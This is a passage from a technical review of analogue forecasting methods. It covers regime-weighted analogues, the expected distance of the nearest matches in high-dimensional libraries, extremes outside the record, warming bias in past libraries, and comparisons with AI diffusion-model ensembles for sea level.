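Analogue weights that add up to one are not necessarily posterior probabilities. Vercellino (2026) makes this point in *Conditional Regime Analog Forecasting with Trajectories*, about a method for financial series. The method sorts the paths before and after each past date into recurring regimes, such as calm or turbulent. It estimates the probability of each future regime given the current one, combines these probabilities with a measure of similarity to the present, and draws complete later paths from the record according to the resulting score. Vercellino calls the combination of regime probabilities "a scoring device, not a joint posterior", because a posterior would need a model of all the regime labels together.

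The difference can be large, even with a single label. Suppose that 80 past dates led to calm and 20 to turbulence, and that the method estimates a 50% chance of turbulence today. Without the similarity term, each date's weight is proportional to the probability of its regime. Both regimes are equally probable, so all 100 dates get the same weight, and the method draws a turbulent future only 20% of the time. To match the 50% estimate, it would have to divide each regime's probability among the dates in that regime.

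In a test on simulated returns with 18 forecast dates, the method's CRPS was 0.0238, compared with 0.0233 for ordinary analogues and 0.0229 for futures drawn at random from the library. The difference from ordinary analogues was not significant. The effective number of analogues (one divided by the sum of the squared weights) averaged 161, about the same as the average number of usable dates in the library. The weights must have been nearly equal, which may explain the lack of a significant difference, so the test provides little evidence about whether regimes help.

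The diagnostic would be useful in weather forecasting too. It gives 3.3 for the four weighted neighbours in the small rain example at the start. The caution about posteriors also applies to the Iowa model, whose posterior covers the bandwidth and the number of neighbours. A weight of 0.57 on some past year does not mean there is a 57% probability that this year will turn out the same way. The posteriors of the two Bayesian models are also flawed, because the Iowa model uses a pseudo-likelihood and the Pennsylvania model lacks a joint distribution.

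### How far away the analogues are

Van den Dool's estimate gives the library needed for one close match. Platzer and colleagues instead work out how far away each of the best K analogues is likely to be. Their argument starts from a count. In a library of L independent states, the number lying within a distance r of the present state follows a Poisson distribution with mean L·rᵈ, where distances are in suitable units and d is the local dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the weather can vary around that state. The k-th analogue lies farther away than r exactly when fewer than k states lie within r, so

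P(r_k > r) = exp(−L·rᵈ) · Σ (L·rᵈ)ˢ / s!,

with the sum running from s = 0 to k − 1. For k of two or more, the average distance is close to (k/L)^(1/d), and its standard deviation is about 1/(d√k) of that average.

They checked this on five years of hourly winds off Brittany. The local dimension was mostly between 7 and 19, with an average near 13, and the effective library was between 1,500 and 3,000 independent states. The formula shows how little a longer archive helps at such dimensions:

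| Local dimension | Library growth needed to halve the distances | Change with a library ten times as long | Change after dropping two thirds of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 68% closer | 73% farther |
| 7 | 128 times | 28% closer | 17% farther |
| 13 | 8,192 times | 16% closer | 9% farther |
| 19 | 524,288 times | 11% closer | 6% farther |

At dimension 13, halving the distances would take about 41,000 years of wind data instead of five.

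High dimension also makes analogues hard to rank, because the best matches are nearly equally distant from the target. Platzer and colleagues note this for a winter day of strong westerly wind. With 2,000 states and a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance of 30 analogues, the best analogue gets about 2.6 times the weight of the 30th at dimension 2, but only about 1.3 times at dimension 13. The choice of variables, which sets the dimension, therefore matters more than elaborate weighting.

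The quality of the matches changes from day to day with the local dimension. On the same scale, the 30th of 2,000 states would be almost 50% farther away at dimension 19 than at dimension 7. The analog ensemble often widens on high-dimension days, since worse matches tend to have more varied outcomes, but the error variance in Iowa and the level variance in Pennsylvania stay the same. A forecaster could estimate the local dimension from how fast the distances grow between the first analogue and the 40th, and use it as a warning of poor matches.

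The theory holds for very long libraries. In the Brittany data, the distances varied less than the theory predicted. Platzer and colleagues compared the distributions only up to the eighth analogue, so figures for the 30th are an extrapolation.

### Extremes outside the record

A weighted mean with positive weights cannot fall outside the range of past outcomes, and neither can an ensemble made of those outcomes. Vercellino notes that this limit makes sampling from past outcomes conservative in unprecedented conditions. A fitted error distribution removes the limit but requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. The table gives the chance of exceeding three thresholds for the outcomes 2, 3, 4, 9 and 12. Both curves have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.1.

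| Threshold | Counting the five outcomes | Normal error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 15 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0% | 0.0003% | 0.2% |

At 20, the two curves differ by a factor of more than 700, and five outcomes are too few to tell them apart. The Pennsylvania model does much better by estimating its degrees of freedom from many gauges over fifteen springs, but its probabilities for a storm bigger than any in those springs still depend on the shape of the curve. The normal curve also gives a 2.6% chance of an outcome below zero. Soil moisture anomalies can be negative but rainfall can't, which is one reason Bopp and colleagues transform the rainfall amounts first.

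Forecasting the change instead of the outcome also allows forecasts outside the range of past outcomes. If today's temperature is 30 °C and the closest past days, at 28 °C, warmed by 3 °C, the forecast is 33 °C, although the past days reached only 31 °C. Platzer and colleagues, in their work on the dynamics of analogue forecasts, point out that forecasts made this way can be inconsistent when the lead time is not short. By then the past day's change reflects where that day started more than where today is heading.

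### A library from a cooler climate

Warming can change the outcome of a weather pattern even when the pattern itself recurs. Saturated air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming. If heavy rain increased at the same rate, a pattern that brought 60 mm in a past climate would bring about 66 mm in one 1.5 °C warmer, so a forecast based on a perfect match from the past climate would be about 6 mm too low.

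Warming is a bigger problem for some of the seven methods than for others. Reforecast analogues and the analog ensemble compare the current forecast, which already includes today's warmer and moister air, with past forecasts. They need only the model's errors to stay the same, and the analog ensemble's archive covers a year or so, in which the climate warms very little. The Pennsylvania projections are the most vulnerable, because they match partly on temperature and Bopp and colleagues describe no step that removes the warming first. Hot days late in the century must therefore take their analogues from the warmest days in the library, whatever the circulation on those days.

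Removing the trend before matching is the usual remedy, and it works better for simulations than for observations. Landsberg and colleagues subtract the average of 100 simulations, which leaves only about a tenth of one simulation's natural variation in the estimated trend. For the single real record, they fit a cubic curve to each calendar month from 1940 to 2024, which gives a less certain estimate. If the years were independent, the standard error of such a curve would be about 0.16 of the year-to-year standard deviation in the middle of the record but 0.43 at its end. Real-time forecasts always depend on the end of the curve, so the anomaly used to find analogues would be off by a good fraction of a typical anomaly. Detrending also corrects only the average, so it would not turn the 60 mm into 66 mm.

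Dropping the oldest data is simpler. McDermott and Wikle suggest fitting the model to only part of the record when the climate is changing, and they limited their test to seven years partly so that the system would not change fundamentally during it. By the distance formula, discarding two thirds of the library makes the analogues only slightly worse when the dimension is high. It makes them much worse in the low-dimensional searches where analogues work best, and it removes rare events in either case.

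A simulated library, like the one used for the multi-year forecasts, avoids this loss but introduces the models' errors. Landsberg and colleagues list the biases of their single model as a limitation, and suggest adding reanalysis data or extended-range forecasts, including those from AI models, to the library.

### Analogues and AI ensembles

AI weather models can now produce large ensembles with little computation, which removes one of the main advantages of analogues. The evidence here comparing the two is indirect. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into forecasts, to predict weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. They tested 500-member ensembles on 184 start dates from 2022 to 2025, at lead times of two to twelve weeks. Their baseline drew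 past sea levels from the same calendar week, which is in effect an analogue ensemble that matches only the date.

The AI ensemble had a better CRPS than the past weeks at every station and lead time. It had a worse variogram score at all four lead times. This score compares the observed difference between each pair of gauges with the differences in the ensemble. If two gauges always rise and fall together, an ensemble can have the right distribution at each and still score poorly by making one high while the other is low. The AI ensemble did worst relative to the past weeks on the pair of Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98.

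Howard and Barnes found that more training data did not close the gap between CRPS skill and variogram skill on the 40-variable Lorenz-96 system. At a lead of ten days, CRPS skill kept growing as they trained on the equivalent of up to 170 years of data, while variogram skill stayed near zero. An ensemble run with the true equations had a much smaller gap. They conclude that the weakness belongs to learned models. It is not limited to neural networks, because a linear regression showed the same pattern.

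Analogues may have an advantage here when each member is a complete past state, because the relations between places then actually occurred. As the matches get worse, such an ensemble becomes more like a random selection of past weeks and its skill approaches zero, whereas the AI ensemble's skill fell below zero. Similarly, in Vercellino's simulation with three financial assets, a random forest that predicted each asset separately had an error of 0.54 in the correlations between them, while the methods that drew whole past paths had errors between 0.13 and 0.18. But a fitted vector model did as well as those methods, with an error of 0.145. The advantage also disappears when a forecaster searches for analogues separately at each place, as the gridded analog ensemble does before its shuffle.

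Howard and Barnes's baseline did not use the state of the ocean at the start of the forecast. Choosing past weeks by their sea-level and temperature maps as well as by date would make it a proper analogue forecast, which could then be compared with the diffusion model on the same two scores.
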